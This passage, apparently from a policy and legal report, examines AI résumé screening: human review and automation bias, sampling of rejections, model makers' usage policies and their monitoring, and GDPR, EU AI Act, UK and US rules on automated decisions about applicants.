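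In a blind second reading, another person judges a sample of the same files without seeing the score or the first decision. If the first reviewer agrees with the model much more often than the blind reader does, the score is probably influencing her. Disagreement doesn't show who was right, so people have to discuss the individual cases. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) suggests comparing people who work alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who see the prediction with evidence for it. It also suggests checking whether reviewers defer to the prediction more for some groups of applicants than for others.

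Employers should also compare outcomes by group at every stage, because a gap may open at one step and narrow at the next. Reviewers don't need to know anyone's group for this. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, and Kaya and Bogers inferred missing genders from first names afterwards. They also found that overall figures can hide differences within a field. Women held 63.7% of the CVs in childcare, for example, yet recruiters contacted men there at a higher rate. An employer can use a gap like this to decide where to investigate, but can't infer the cause from it.

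Appeal figures need the same caution. If ten of 950 rejected applicants appeal and six succeed, the employer has found six mistakes, but it can't conclude that 60% of its rejections were wrong, because the people with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal. If nobody appeals, perhaps nobody knew how, or perhaps, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes, people feared being disadvantaged if they complained. The paper recommends measuring how accessible the process is, how long it takes and how often it leads to a correction.

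### Sixty files or 950

The employer with a thousand applicants still has 950 unread files. At three minutes each, they take 47.5 hours, a little more than one person's working week. Suppose that 5% of these rejections are wrongful, or about 48 people. If the recruiter reads only 60 of the files, chosen at random, she needs three hours. The chance that they include at least one wrongful rejection is

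1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The employer is therefore very likely to learn that its system rejects qualified people. But the sample will contain only about three of the 48, and the other 45 or so will stay rejected.

This assumes that the recruiter recognises every wrongful rejection she reads. If she recognises 60% of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 84%. Finding none is also weak evidence that there are none, because if 1% of all the rejections were wrongful, a sample of 60 would miss them all more than half the time.

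Sampling helps an employer monitor its system, but it doesn't protect each applicant as individual review does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes overseers who can override a single output before it does harm from those who study results over days or weeks to prevent future harm. After reading 60 files, the employer might discover that its software loses text from two-column résumés and repair it before the next vacancy. The programmer ranked 400th benefits only if she is in the sample, a chance of about one in 16, or if the employer goes back to the other files.

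An employer that samples should therefore decide beforehand how many wrongful rejections will make it read every file, and hold the rejection emails until the review is finished. It can also read the files where mistakes are most likely, such as those just below the cutoff or those from which the software extracted suspiciously little text. This should catch more wrongful rejections per hour of reading, but it cannot replace the random sample, because hand-picked files cannot show how common mistakes are overall.

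Reading all 950 files would take about an hour for each wrongful rejection found, if the recruiter missed none. An hour is worth spending to keep a family from wrongly losing its housing benefit. An employer filling one post may decide that an hour is too long, but it should then stop telling applicants that a person reviews every application.

### Alternatives to reading every case

One way to save time is to let the model approve people automatically and have a person review only the refusals. Anthropic's rules make a similar exception for favourable decisions. In a benefits office that approves 80% of claims, this removes four-fifths of the reading. In the hiring example it saves almost no time, because 950 of the 1,000 outcomes are refusals. Wrong approvals also do harm when places are scarce, since each person the model wrongly puts in the top 50 takes a place from somebody else. A reviewer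 who sees only refusals knows what the model decided before she opens the file, so the office should mix in some approved claims and hide the model's decisions.

An employer could instead automate the cases in which the model is confident and give people the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that this design worked best in an online fact-checking experiment. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain statements hardly improved their accuracy. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

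Job applicants have a claim to an explanation and a hearing, which has no equivalent in fact-checking. The design also needs a model whose stated probabilities are accurate, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90%. A résumé score of 60 is not a probability. And a model that receives only half of the programmer's work history may reject her with complete confidence, so that her file never reaches a person.

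A lottery avoids fine distinctions that the evidence cannot support. If 400 of the thousand applicants meet every stated criterion and the recruiter has time to read 50 applications, drawing the 50 at random gives each qualified applicant a 12.5% chance of being read. An applicant who enters ten such lotteries has about a 74% chance of being read by at least one employer, whereas a model shared by all ten employers might rank that applicant 400th every time. But someone still has to decide who qualifies for the draw, and a wrongful rejection at that stage is as final as before. The employer also gives up any real information in the ranking, so a lottery makes most sense among candidates the employer can't reliably tell apart.

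Structured criteria make errors easier to find. The model fills in a checklist and quotes its evidence, and a fixed rule written by the employer combines the answers. To write that rule, the employer has to decide in advance whether a missing qualification means rejection, a further check or a possible exception. Roy and colleagues warn that this choice would otherwise be left to the model. The main weakness is that the model can misread the résumé, and the worst of the four models in their study detected only 26% of removed requirements. For a few essential requirements, the employer can ask applicants directly on the form.

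Finally, the employer can keep the model out of the decision and use it for other work. In the experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, the AI conducted interviews, and human recruiters made the decisions using the interview and a standardised test. A model can still shape the result if it writes the questions or the summary, as it did for several recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed. People must also read every résumé, which takes 50 hours for a thousand. Closing the vacancy after the first 300 applications would cut this to 15 hours but favour those who saw the advertisement first.

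## What do the model makers' own rules require?

An employer that checks 60 of its 950 rejections and sends the other 890 unread may be breaking a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each attach a usage policy to their models, and all three policies restrict automated decisions about people. Customers who buy Anthropic's models through the reseller Carahsoft, for example, agree to use them only in compliance with Anthropic's policy. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk, notes that the policy also covers organisations that use Anthropic's model Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of products that contain it. A vendor and the employer that buys its screening tool could therefore both be in breach over the same rejection.

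### The current wording

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions "without human supervision" if they materially harm individual rights in a high-risk domain. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person, meaning someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, "meaningfully review" every high-risk recommendation and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the decision. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*.

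| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Effective 20 November 2026 | Effective 12 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| What needs a person | Decisions and other steps that materially affect someone | Recommendations in 11 listed areas | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights |
| What the person does | Human review, undefined | Meaningful review, with authority to change the result | Human supervision, undefined |
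| When | Not stated | Before the decision takes effect | Not stated |
| Duty to tell the person affected | None | Yes | None |
| University admissions | Covered, under "education" | Covered explicitly | Not among the examples |

A meaningful review needs authority, knowledge, information and time. Anthropic explicitly requires the first two and leaves the others to the word "meaningfully". Michael McDonald would not have qualified, because he understood the humanities grants but lacked the authority to save them. A recruiter with ten years' experience who confirms 200 rejections in ten minutes is qualified and has authority, so any dispute would be about whether she reviewed them meaningfully.

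OpenAI doesn't say who must review a decision, what they must look at or whether they must do it before the rejection goes out. An employer could argue that it is enough for someone to click "confirm", or to review a rejection only on appeal. Google requires "supervision", which is probably even less demanding, since a manager who watches the weekly rejection rate can be said to supervise a system without opening any applications. Employment is the first example Google gives, so an employer would have only a weak argument that a rejection harms no "individual rights" because nobody has a right to a particular job. Google doesn't list education, but its list only gives examples, so admissions may well be covered.

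Some uses are forbidden even with careful human review. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic bans emotion recognition in any setting, with the same exceptions. A tool that scores a candidate's nervousness in a video interview therefore clearly breaches Anthropic's policy, but under OpenAI's the employer could question whether an interview with an outsider takes place in a workplace. OpenAI also bans evaluating people on their "personal traits". Read literally, this would cover a screener that rates applicants for enthusiasm. OpenAI's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, so the ban is probably aimed at more harmful practices. An engineer can avoid the question by scoring evidence of skills instead.

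All three companies can also make exceptions. OpenAI grants them to particular partners case by case, and Google makes them where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Anthropic may write different restrictions into its contracts with some government customers. Someone who loses a benefit therefore can't be sure from the public policy which rules the agency agreed to.

### How the rules changed

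Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, prohibited much of what the company now permits. It barred businesses from "making automated decisions about the employability of individuals". The ban may not have covered a recruiter who read Claude's assessment and then made up her own mind, because that decision was not automated. The policy did not mention university admissions.

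Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, replaced the ban with conditional permission. It classed résumé screening as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review any decision about an individual before it became final. *Updating our usage policy*, Anthropic's announcement of the change, explained that such decisions can have significant consequences for people and require specialised expertise. Both versions of the policy ruled out a rejection that nobody had reviewed, but from June 2024 an engineer could build a résumé screener on Claude without wondering whether the project was prohibited. The new policy also added admissions, but its wording concerned testing companies that score or rank prospective students, so it arguably didn't cover a university's own admissions office.

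The third version took effect on 15 September 2025. Anthropic wrote in its *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, that its high-risk requirements applied to outputs that were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Hiring fits this distinction badly because a vendor sells scores to an employer, which is business to business, but the scores then determine what happens to applicants. The policy itself still covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", according to ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms. A vendor that read only the announcement could therefore have thought itself exempt, despite good reason in the policy to doubt it.

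The current version, which Anthropic released on 8 October 2026, drops the consumer-facing limit. It applies to anyone who uses the company's products to make high-risk recommendations, which include "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic said its requirements for these recommendations have not changed and that it rewrote the section only to clarify which ones it covers.

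That is hard to accept for disclosure, because the current policy is the first that clearly entitles a rejected applicant to learn that AI was involved. In 2024 a business had to inform its "customers or end users", and the end user of a screening tool is more naturally the recruiter than the applicant. In 2025 it had to inform people only if it showed them the model's output directly, and applicants seldom see their scores.

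A less noticed change concerns who is responsible for the model's output. In 2024 Anthropic made the customer's business responsible for its accuracy and appropriateness. The current wording is "the qualified person remains responsible". Anthropic would presumably still act against the employer's account, since the employer is its customer. But the employer can now cite the clause to blame its own recruiter, who is the qualified person in this case.

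OpenAI has broadened its rule. The October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions". The November 2026 version refers to "actions", which it defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person. Under the old wording, a vendor could argue, as Workday does against Mobley, that its tool only ranks applicants and the employer decides. The new wording could cover the ranking itself as one of those steps, if it determines which applications anyone opens.

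An employer that began screening applicants with Claude in early 2024 has now worked under four wordings of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic revises the policy about once a year, so a screening tool that complied when an engineer built it may stop complying without any change to its code. Someone has to be responsible for checking that it still complies.

### A ranking of 1,000 résumés

Suppose Claude ranks the thousand applicants for the backend job, the recruiter reads the top 50, and the system rejects the other 950. Anthropic lists ranking as a high-risk recommendation, so a qualified person must review it before the employer acts on it. On the better reading, someone must consider each of the 950 before the employer rejects them, because the duty of disclosure is owed to the individual who is "the subject of a decision", which implies a separate decision for each applicant. The recruiter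 might argue that the list was a single recommendation and that she reviewed it, but she didn't consider the programmer in 400th place. Reviewing a random sample of 60 doesn't satisfy the clause either, though it may help with monitoring.

The employer must also tell all 1,000 applicants, including the eight it interviews, that it used AI. It must not skip review for the candidates Claude recommends. Anthropic waives review for some wholly favourable decisions, but only those on insurance claims, coverage of care, access to healthcare programmes and public benefits. The recruiter who moved an agent's approved candidates on to interview "almost blindly" would probably have breached the current policy if that agent ran on Claude.

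With an OpenAI model, the 950 unread rejections also look like a breach, because the system took a step that materially affected each person's chance of employment and nobody reviewed it. The employer's best defence would be that the recruiter reviewed the ranking as a whole, and OpenAI's undefined term makes that defence easier to argue than Anthropic's does. With Google's Gemini, an employer that samples its rejections and acts on what it finds can reasonably claim to be supervising the system.

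### A summary for the recruiter

Suppose the model writes half a page on each applicant, and the recruiter reads all thousand summaries and makes every decision. This would raise few problems under OpenAI's and Google's rules, since a person decides each case. Anthropic exempts internal "summarization, or analysis" as long as it is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". If this exemption applies, Anthropic doesn't require the employer to have a qualified reviewer or to notify the applicants.

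The words "ultimate" and "delivered" are hard to apply to hiring. When a model gives medical advice, it is easy to tell an internal draft from the advice the patient receives. In hiring, nearly everything the model produces stays inside the company, and the applicant receives only an email. An employer could therefore call a score of 58 on the recruiter's dashboard "internal analysis". That reading would exempt almost every screening tool, which Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended, since it lists screening and ranking by name.

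A more sensible test is whether the output includes a recommendation on how to treat the applicant. "Weak match, do not advance" is a recommendation, even at the bottom of a summary, while "Four years of Python at two companies" only describes the applicant. "Meets five of the seven requirements" is harder to classify because it reads like a description, but a recruiter with a thousand summaries will sort by the number, which turns it into a ranking. An engineer who wants to rely on the exemption should leave out totals and verdicts.

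Even a purely descriptive summary can lead to an applicant's rejection if it leaves something out, yet the policy treats the rejection as the recruiter's own decision.

Anthropic relies on a similar distinction in its own recruiting. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (July 2025), the company wrote that it does not let Claude make hiring decisions but uses it to develop interview questions, transcribe interviews and "identify candidates to source", which means finding people to approach about a job. A person Claude fails to identify receives neither an approach nor a rejection. Under the 2026 wording, it is debatable whether choosing whom to approach is "screening", or whether a person becomes a candidate only by applying.

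### A missing licence

In the third case a hospital is hiring nurses, and its system automatically rejects anyone without a nursing licence. If the application form asks whether the applicant has a licence and ordinary code acts on the answer, no language model is involved and no usage policy applies. Suppose instead that Claude reads each résumé to look for the licence. Anthropic exempts a fixed rule if the model "exercises no judgment about the individual".

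Even when the rule is fixed, checking whether an applicant meets it often takes judgment. One résumé might give a licence number and an expiry date, but another might list "RN, renewal pending", or a Polish licence with an application for recognition under way, and the model has to decide what counts. It also has to decide what it means when no licence is listed, since a nurse with 15 years on hospital wards may have left it out. The models in Roy and colleagues' audit differed widely in how often they detected a missing requirement, which suggests that the task requires judgment.

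For the same reason, the exemption doesn't cover a fixed rule such as "Reject everyone who scores below 60" if the model used judgment to produce the score. Nor does it cover a formula that combines the answers from a checklist the model filled in using judgment. The exemption seems safe to rely on only when the model copies a value from a field that allows no interpretation, and the hospital hardly needs a language model for that task.

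OpenAI makes no exception for fixed rules, so on a literal reading an automatic rejection for a missing licence needs human review if an OpenAI model was involved. Google makes no exception either, though a manager who wrote the rule and checks how it works could say she supervises it. The hospital can avoid most of these arguments by asking about the licence on the form and sending unclear answers to a person.

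### What a model maker can see

Anthropic and OpenAI monitor how customers use their models. If Anthropic suspects a customer of breaking its rules, it may warn the customer or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also cut off access, and it lets customers appeal.

Monitoring can easily reveal that a customer is screening applicants, because the requests contain résumés, criteria and an instruction to return a score. But the requests don't show what the customer does with the scores, which is what the rules on review cover. If a customer scores a thousand applicants in ten minutes, the model maker can't tell whether a recruiter reads every file the next day or the employer rejects 950 people that night. The maker also wouldn't normally know whether anyone told the applicants about the AI. It can see what happens after scoring if an agent scores an applicant and then sends the rejection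 email itself, because both steps pass through the model. A maker could search for that pattern, though neither company's policy mentions doing so.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers also back up their policies by training models to refuse prohibited requests. This doesn't help much here either, because a request to score a résumé is permitted only if a person will review the answer, and the request can be worded identically whether or not anyone will.

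Developers used to submit their applications to OpenAI for review and wait for approval, which gave it a better opportunity than it has now to ask who would read a proposed hiring tool's rejections. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI let developers go ahead without waiting, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register at all and relied on monitoring instead. Approving every product in advance would be a huge task today, but a model maker could still ask who reads the rejections when a customer's traffic shows that it screens people in bulk.

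Published enforcement suggests that monitoring can catch misuse when the model writes the offending material. Search Engine Journal describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which about 70 websites posing as independent local news outlets were linked to an advertising agency based in France. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Anthropic removed the Claude account and banned the organisation behind it. The model's output was evidence in Anthropic's own records, but an employer's failure to have a person read a job application leaves no such evidence there.

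Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its policy to publish the sanctions it imposes, so outsiders cannot reliably count how often either has acted over hiring or admissions. Marks & Clerk ask whether contract terms are a sufficient remedy or whether governments need to enforce the rules. A model maker loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, and the clause benefits people with whom the maker has no dealings. Colorado exempts models whose policies forbid such use, which may also give makers a reason to write strict clauses whether or not they enforce them.

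A rejected applicant can do little to enforce the policy herself. She is not a party to the contract and probably can't sue under it. She can report misuse to the model maker, but only if she knows whose model the employer used. Anthropic is the only one of the three that requires disclosure, and even its policy doesn't require the employer to tell her that.

### Models on the employer's own computers

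Some makers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model. An employer that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't send résumés to the maker, so the maker can't monitor how the employer uses the model or cut off its access.

Models that can be downloaded may still come with rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who uses the model to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which begins by forbidding uses that violate the law or other people's rights. Unlawful discrimination in hiring would breach that prohibition, but rejecting an applicant without human review would breach it only where the law requires a review.

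An employer that finds Anthropic's clause inconvenient can therefore switch its screening to a downloaded model, often by changing little more than the address to which its software sends prompts. Some employers will have good reasons to switch, such as keeping applicants' data on their own computers. Meta could still act on a breach of its licence, but it would have to learn of the breach from someone else, such as an employee or an applicant's lawyer.

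## What does the law require in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

An employer that switches to a downloaded model is no longer bound by Anthropic's usage policy, but data-protection law still applies. The European Union's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A rejected applicant can use it to complain to a regulator or sue for compensation. The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI, but those on hiring do not start until December 2027. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened the rule on automated decisions in its version.

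### Rejections that nobody reviewed

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers automatic rejection of job applicants, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this right as a prohibition, so an employer can break the rule even if no applicant objects.

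Clicking "confirm" isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, EU data-protection authorities wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who spends three seconds on each rejection can't consider all the relevant data, even if she has the authority to change the decision.

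According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may make such decisions only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or EU or national law authorises them. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an applicant who fears losing her chance at the job isn't really free to refuse. Legal authorisation matters mainly to public agencies.

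The remaining justification is necessity. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with a thousand has a weaker case, since one recruiter could read them all in 50 hours. Its ranking also puts qualified people below the cutoff, so it removes more than the irrelevant applications.

An employer that relies on consent or necessity must still let the applicant give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. She can use these safeguards only after the rejection, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a review beforehand.

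The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin and trade-union membership. An automated decision can't be based on such data without the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An employer that uses a language model will find it hard to guarantee that a decision isn't based on sensitive data, because the model processes everything in the application, including any explanation of a medical leave like Chad Markey's.

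### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman, the lender refused her a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday says of employers in Mobley's lawsuit.

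In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

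The employer rejected the 950 unread applicants on the ranking alone. Article 22 prohibits this unless an exception applies, and the judgment is hardly needed to reach that conclusion. The judgment matters more if the recruiter opens all thousand files but nearly always follows the score, because the score may then count as the decision even though a person signed off on every rejection.

The judges set no percentage for "strongly". In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time, which is close to "almost all cases". But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself, and an employer could answer it with the results of the blind second reading described earlier.

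A hiring vendor may have defences that SCHUFA lacked. The judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so a vendor whose customers often depart from its rankings could get a different result (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Many vendors also process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer, not the vendor, must comply with Article 22. The gap in protection that concerned the judges is smaller when one employer both produces the score and acts on it. But their broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on having a separate scoring company, so an employer would be unwise to rely on that difference.

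### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the resulting judgment, the customer could demand an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

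A company can no longer withhold information from a person just by claiming that it is a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet with a language model. An employer can describe its prompt, criteria and cutoff, but the model's written reason for a score may omit factors that affected it. An employer that forwards that reason to the applicant could therefore be giving her a false account.

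The employer would get better evidence by testing changes to the application. Suppose it restores the four years of work history that the software lost, runs the programmer's application 20 times and sees her average score rise from 58 to 74. It can then tell her that the missing job made a difference of about 16 points. If it ranks applicants, the employer would also have to check where a score of 74 would have placed her. It can run these tests only if it has kept the extracted text and the prompt and can still run the same version of the model.

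This right clearly covers only automated decisions. If a recruiter properly considered the programmer's file along with the score, and the score didn't determine the result, the GDPR may not entitle the programmer to an explanation of the score.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, included a change to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Beyond Simplification* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An employer could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so the employer with a thousand applicants would no longer have to explain why nobody could spend 50 hours reading the applications. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in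 employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The change has not become law. The first draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A long list of GDPR changes in the Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), doesn't mention the article. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

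The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on a position. *Kraj cookie bannera?*, an article in the Croatian business weekly *Lider*, reports that members have tabled 1,840 amendments and that the lead negotiators are aiming for committee votes before February 2027. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged in December 2026, though Parliament could revive the Commission's version.

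Some supporters of reform think the Council has been too cautious. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv says in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council's text gives more power to the same regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

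### Hiring and education under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs and systems that determine access to education among the high-risk uses. Systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits are also high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. Software that only turns a CV into plain text could qualify for the exemption, but a model that scores applicants can't.

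Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The design must also let them remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Experiments in which reviewers copied a model's bias suggest that awareness won't be enough to prevent it.

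Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant to the system's purpose. A résumé with half of the applicant's career missing arguably doesn't meet that requirement. The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

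Neither article requires a person to read every application. The AI Act and the GDPR both apply, however, and an employer might satisfy the AI Act's rules on oversight and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, if a trained reviewer who can halt the process checks a sample of 60 out of 950 rejections, the other 890 people have still received automated decisions.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so an employer has this duty even when a recruiter considers the applicant's file and makes the final choice. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same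 right.

### Who owes what

An employer that buys a screening tool is normally only the deployer. If the employer's own engineers write a prompt, connect it to a general model and use the result to screen applicants, the employer also becomes the provider and takes on the duties that a vendor would otherwise have.

| Duty under the AI Act | Employer buys a screener | Employer builds one on a general model |
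|---|---|---|
| Document the general model for those who build on it | Model maker, to the vendor | Model maker, to the employer |
| Manage risks, test accuracy, write technical documentation, design for oversight, register the system | Vendor | Employer |
| Assign trained overseers, monitor the system, keep logs, tell applicants | Employer | Employer |
| Explain the decision to a rejected applicant | Employer | Employer |

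An engineer who builds a screener in days therefore takes on much more work than building it. The employer needs evidence of the screener's accuracy, which the model maker can't provide because it hasn't tested the employer's prompt or criteria. The maker's duty to supply documentation also mostly doesn't apply to free, open-source models, so an employer that downloads one may have to work out the model's limits itself.

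One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she asks ChatGPT for a percentage match. This may also make her employer the provider under the Act, because an organisation becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. Pasting in a résumé and asking for a score arguably does this, even if nobody at the company intended to build an AI system.

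### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the EU postponed them, the news agency Anadolu reports (Pala, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include screening software, and in August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Mondaq, the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards are ready before enforcement begins, and it does not change the substance of the Act's risk-based framework. Articles 14, 26 and 86 therefore don't yet bind an employer that screens applicants with a language model.

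Other rules already apply, including the GDPR in full and discrimination law. An employer may have to justify a seemingly neutral screen that disadvantages older applicants, whether or not a person reviewed the results. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education. The Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment, so a tool that scores a candidate's nervousness in a video interview is illegal in the EU, whether or not "workplace" in OpenAI's policy covers recruitment. Since August 2025, model makers have also had to document their general-purpose models.

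Mondaq reports that the amendments allow organisations to process personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, even in systems that are not high-risk. Previously, an employer that wanted to compare its screener's results by ethnic group had reason to worry that collecting the data would break the law.

According to Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news, the campaign group Finance Watch warned that the delay could leave someone denied a loan by a biased model with no recourse, and that the person might never know about the decision. "No recourse" is too strong, because the GDPR still applies and the SCHUFA judgment concerned this kind of credit score. The warning is more accurate for people whose cases received some human review. Until December 2027, the AI Act gives them no right to learn that a model advised the reviewer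 or what part it played.

The delay may also last longer for some applicants than the new date suggests. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a screener in 2027 and doesn't change it could stay outside the rules for years, though probably not if it replaces the underlying model every few months.

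Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive. She considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic because they allow more time without fixing the underlying problem. Her argument has some force for employers that build their own screeners. A firm of 30 people that builds one to rank applicants for a single vacancy will have to manage its risks, prepare technical documentation and register it, although the Act lightens some requirements for small companies.

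But some of these duties take little effort compared with how much they help the applicant. One sentence on the application form is enough to tell a thousand people that a model will help assess them. The case for lighter rules is much stronger for the provider's paperwork than for notice and explanation, but the postponement delayed all three.

### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved UK law in the direction that the Commission later proposed for the EU. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

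A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An employer must consider how far the decision depends on profiling when judging this. To make a solely automated decision, the employer no longer needs consent, contractual necessity or a special law. It can usually rely on its legitimate interests, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data. But it must give the people affected information about these decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

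A British employer may therefore reject the 950 applicants on the ranking alone, as long as it provides these safeguards. In the EU, the same rejections are unlawful unless an exception applies. The programmer in 400th place gets a human review only if she asks for one. If one in ten of the 950 asked, the recruiter would have 95 files to read, which would take less than five hours at three minutes each.

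Whether a decision counts as automated depends largely on what the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO treated the red-rated rejections in its case study as automated even though a manager had made them, so many employers may owe applicants safeguards they have never set up. The government can also make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement, which could increase or reduce the number of decisions treated as automated.

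Employers should assess the risks before they start using a screener. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, written for the former Article 22, tells organisations to carry out a data-protection impact assessment that identifies the risks to individuals and shows how the organisation will deal with them. The reform did not remove the duty to assess high-risk uses of personal data, which comes from a different part of the law.

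The CJEU issued the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider them but don't have to follow them. This gives a UK vendor more room to argue that its score is only advice. The AI Act can still apply to British employers, because it covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. A London company that ranks applicants for a job in its Dublin office will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, and it may already have to comply with the EU's stricter Article 22 for that vacancy.

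## What does the law require in the United States?

No federal law in the United States resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. In most states, an employer may reject 950 applicants based on a model's ranking without opening their applications or telling them about the model. Discrimination law still applies, whether or not a person reviewed the decisions. A few states have added other duties. Colorado's go furthest on human review and are due to start on 1 January 2027.

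### Comparing selection rates

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. It covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate laws cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. Title VII forbids deliberate discrimination, and it also forbids practices with a disparate impact unless the employer can justify them.

A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The applicants must first show that a particular practice, such as a score cutoff, disadvantages their group. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have served it as well and harmed the group less.

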